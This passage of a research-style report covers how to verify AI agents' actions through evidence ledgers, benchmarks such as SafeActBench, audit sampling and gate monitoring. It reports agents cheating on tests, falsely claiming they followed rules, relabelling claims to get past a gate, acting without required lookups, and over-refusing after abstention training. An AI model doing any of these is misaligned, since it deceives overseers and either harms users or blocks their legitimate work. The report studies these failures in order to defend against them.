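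*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists which part of the record a claim must cite. A claim that the agent called a tool must cite the call. If the claim is that the agent never called the tool, there is no call to cite, so the claim can only name the tool, and software must search the log for it. Software does the mechanical checks first, and a language model checks only the claims that need interpretation.

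A checker can also find few false labels because it can't check most of them. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) required coding agents to give each shell command a type, such as "collect information" or "change state", and a reason. Software then compared the type with what the command did to the files. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs.

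The comparison proved a declared type false in only three of the 49 runs. In most of the others, the agents had cheated with file-editing tools, for which the software assigned the type itself, so there was no declaration to check. Testers should therefore report how many labels the software could check, as well as how many it found to be false. The agents' written reasons were much more useful than the declared types, since they disclosed the cheating in 44 runs, including those three. Agents may stop disclosing it, though, if developers penalize such admissions in training.

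### Why a correct outcome is not enough

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they made it this morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and since the customer told the truth, the result is correct. A test based only on the result would count this as a success, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who was lying.

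In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They turned each of an airline's rules into a short program that looks up the facts the rule depends on. For every change an agent made, software ran the program and searched the log before that change for the same lookup, or another that would have returned the same information. If it found none, the change was a near miss. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed something reached the right result without a required lookup. Agents most often skipped looking up a flight's status.

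Two models each wrote a version of the detector, a search program, and one of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand to test both versions. One version made no errors, but more than half of the near misses the other flagged were false alarms.

Adding a guard doesn't necessarily make an agent check more. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measured how often agents skipped a required lookup before making a change, counting only successful runs. A plain agent skipped it before 25.4% of its changes to airline bookings and 47.6% of its changes to retail orders. With an existing guard called PolicyGuard, the figures were 32.5% and 47.3%. PolicyGuide, which guides the agent through the whole task, reduced them to 15.6% and 34.7%.

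Testers can't rely on error messages or the agent's own report to find wrong outcomes. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of the failures on a set of airline tasks left the database in a wrong state without any error message. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

### SafeActBench

SafeActBench, the test set published in October 2026 with *From Evidence to Action*, scores whether each action was correct and whether it had support. It contains 656 cases in six domains: customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only has to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate with tools and then carry out one or more actions, or establish that none is justified.

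The central rule uses the list of requirements R(*a*) for an action *a*:

Supported(*a*) ⇔ every *r* in R(*a*) is established before *a*.

An "Evidence Ledger" stores each established fact with the tool call it came from and the record it describes, so the evaluator can reject a refund of charge C2 that relies on the amount of C1. The rule also covers the results of earlier actions, so if a refund returns the ID R42, a later message that needs the refund's ID has to use R42.

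Ordinary software replays each run and checks the tools, targets, values and order of events. It doesn't read the agent's reasoning or use a language model as a judge. People reviewed 300 of its verdicts on whether an action had support and found that it had wrongly accepted three of 150 actions and wrongly rejected two of 150. An earlier version also rejected four valid runs because of a date-handling error, which the researchers fixed before the main tests.

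The table shows the percentage of cases that five agents got completely right, each running in software associated with its model.

| Agent | Judging a fixed action | No action justified | One action | Several actions in a chain | Several actions with branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
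| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

Opus 5 judged 97.7% of the fixed actions correctly but completed only 60.3% of the single-action tasks. The two sets of cases were different, so the researchers also ran three DeepSeek and GLM agents on the same 100 cases in both ways. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly when they were given the action and all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to do everything themselves.

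Much of this gap disappeared in another experiment, which gave agents the proposed action but still made them find the evidence. Opus 5 in Claude Code judged 94.9% of these cases correctly, compared with 100% when it also received the evidence. For one DeepSeek agent, the gap shrank from 43 points to 11. The gaps were smaller partly because this experiment scored only the decision, but the result also suggests that agents do better when they are given a specific action to assess.

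This is encouraging because gates assess specific actions. But the judges that scored above 95% had complete evidence, while a gate has only what the agent has collected and must first identify what is missing.

On single actions, Opus 5 in Claude Code acted before finishing the required lookups in 38.8% of the runs where it attempted an action. When it finished them first, it always succeeded. Across all ten combinations of model and software, 37% to 67% of attempts came too early. Nine of the ten succeeded at least 93% of the time when they finished the lookups first.

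When no action was justified, 22% to 63% of runs stopped before finishing the investigation. These runs count as failures although the agents changed nothing, so a low score in that column doesn't mean that an agent is dangerous. GLM-5.2's overall failure rate in single-action cases was almost the same in two programs, but its errors were different. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1%. In the other program, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so harmless errors had replaced many of the dangerous ones. A company should therefore count the two kinds of error separately and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the software around it.

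The test also needs tasks with several actions, because each step can pass its own check while the task as a whole breaks a rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem for rules such as approval thresholds and authority limits. For example, if refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, an agent could issue three $200 refunds to the same customer without seeking approval for any of them.

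### Taking away the evidence

SafeActBench also tested what agents do when decisive evidence is missing. It made one necessary record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases, without changing the request or the tools. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen agents still acted in 20 to 23 of these cases.

In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted, it had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. A gate has to check what the tool returned, because one that checked only whether the agent had called the right tool could have let almost all of these runs through.

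For 22 cases, the researchers also made a version in which the record was available but violated a requirement. These records cut the share of runs in which the agent acted by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 points for missing records. The two sets of cases differ, so this is only weak evidence that agents notice a violated requirement more readily than a missing record.

In another version, the requester said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This made the agents more careful, and they acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. Explicitly warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had little effect, and they still acted in 20 or 21 cases. Testers should therefore include missing, contradictory and vouched-for evidence, since an agent that handles one of these well may handle another badly.

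The researchers also gave agents their own evidence ledger, but this structured record did not always improve their decisions. When software organized the evidence and did some of the lookups, all ten combinations improved, though seven gained one point or less. When the agent chose its own lookups, one of the four agents tested on all 570 interactive cases improved by 11.6 points and the other three got worse.

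### When a premise stops holding

An action can also lose its support after the agent has planned it. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests whether models then withdraw the right actions. Suppose action A depends on fact *p*, action B can rely on either *p* or *q*, and action C depends on neither. If *p* turns out to be false, the agent should withdraw A and continue with B and C. It should resume A only once A has support again.

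Three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters attempted 350 such scenarios under three different prompts. The models received a complete list of what each action depended on. In the largest group of scenarios, events removed the support for 372 planned actions. Under one prompt, the three models withdrew 17, 15 and 0 of these actions, and no model withdrew more than 6% of the affected actions in any group. Only one of the 3,150 runs fully matched the correct policy.

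The models did especially badly when someone revoked a permission that other permissions derived from. They correctly withdrew at most 4 of 55 dependent actions in one group and 3 of 61 in another.

Abouzahra also replayed the models' answers through a simulated gate, which stopped every forbidden action while the number of attempts stayed the same. Testers should report attempts and completed actions separately, because otherwise readers may credit the model for actions the gate blocked. The gate had access to the simulator's record of what was forbidden, so the result shows that blocking worked but not that a real gate could identify which actions to block.

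Training helped but introduced new errors. After training on similar scenarios, the smallest model withdrew 71% of the affected actions in the largest group, up from 5%. A version trained on simpler scenarios wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that another valid source still supported. Both trained versions also stopped reporting false claims of authority, which the untrained model had reported in 114 of 150 cases.

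Frontier models would probably do much better on this test, but they would still face a harder problem in real work, where nobody gives them a list of dependencies.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

An agent can score well without any skill by giving every claim the same label. If it labels everything "inferred", it never presents a guess as an observation. If it labels everything "assumed", its mislabelling rate is zero, because no label is stronger than the support for the claim. In either case, a gate that allows deletions only on observed claims will block all of the agent's deletions, including the supported ones.

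The untrained models in NAQD had a similar advantage. They withdrew none of the 34 actions that still had another source of support, but only because they hardly withdrew anything.

Matched pairs of cases expose these strategies. The cases in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether the agent should act. To test a gate on deletions, the user could ask the agent in both cases to delete a volume if only staging uses it. The lookup shows that only staging uses the volume in one case, and that the live website uses it too in the other. The agent and gate score a point only if they get both cases right.

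| Strategy | Unsupported deletions let through | Supported deletions blocked | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything "observed" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label everything "inferred", or refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Allow half of all deletions at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Make an independent error in 10% of cases | 10% | 10% | 81% |

*AgentAbstain* uses 263 such pairs. The best of its 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should act and held back in 65.4% of those where it should not. For Opus, the rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. Newer models have replaced these two, but testers should still publish both rates, because the better choice of model depends on how much damage a wrong action would do.

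Training a model to hold back can replace unsupported answers with unnecessary refusals. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had trained to decline questions when they couldn't support an answer. One declined 395 questions that did have answers, and the original model had answered 43% of those correctly. Some of the loss occurred because the training followed a stricter rule than the test.

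Developers can also replay a gate over old successful runs to estimate how much good work it would block. *NOMOS* (2026) did this for gates based on written policies. The worst rule in the airline set, which required confirmation before a booking, would have refused five of six bookings in successful runs. With only six bookings, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 36% to nearly 100%. Some refusals may also have been right, since a successful run can include a near miss. A person should therefore review the refused actions before anyone loosens the rule.

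### How many labels to check

Once the gate is in use, reviewers can compare a sample of labels with the log. If a share *e* of the labels is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false, that chance has to be at most 5% when *e* is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 299.

Reviewers therefore need to check about 300 labels and find none that are false. They can estimate this number by dividing three by the error rate they want to rule out. If they find one false label, they need a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

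| Error rate to rule out | Labels needed if none is false | Labels needed if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Reviewers should choose the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps drawing small samples will eventually get one without errors by chance. They also need to allow for the false labels they miss. If they recognize only 80% of false labels, they have to check 373 labels without finding an error to rule out a 1% error rate. A sample of 300 labels from one session is much weaker evidence than 300 from different tasks, since one faulty tool could affect every label in that session.

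The thresholds for action depend on how often the claims are true, and the same arithmetic applies there. Deleting a volume with a backup required claims that are true at least 97% of the time, so 99 checked claims without an error would be enough. Without a backup, the threshold was 99.9%, so reviewers would need about 3,000 checked claims without an error. Few companies will have that many comparable deletions to check, which is another reason to have a person approve deletions when there is no backup.

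Reviewers should sample more heavily from labels that opened the gate. In the earlier example of targeted mislabelling, an agent labelled 620 claims "observed". Twenty of those labels were false, and all 20 were among the 50 that allowed a deletion. Checking 50 of the 620 at random would find about 1.6 false labels on average, while checking the 50 that allowed a deletion would find all 20. Reviewers should still check a few of the other labels, and some of the blocked actions, to find out whether the gate is stopping good work.

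### Signs that a gate is failing

Between audits, software can watch for changes in how the agent and gate behave. What is normal depends on the model. In the tests by Bobadilla and colleagues, 54% of one model's tool calls collected information, compared with 25% of the other's. A company should therefore compare an agent with its own earlier record on similar tasks. These changes deserve an investigation:

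- The share of "observed" labels rises, but the agent doesn't read more tool results.
- After a block, the agent changes a label to "observed" and tries again without a new lookup.
- More and more claims cite the same tool result, including claims about other records.
- The agent makes more of its changes through tools that the gate doesn't cover.
- Users approve nearly every question the gate asks, and do so within a second or two.
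- Near misses become more common while the share of successful tasks stays the same.
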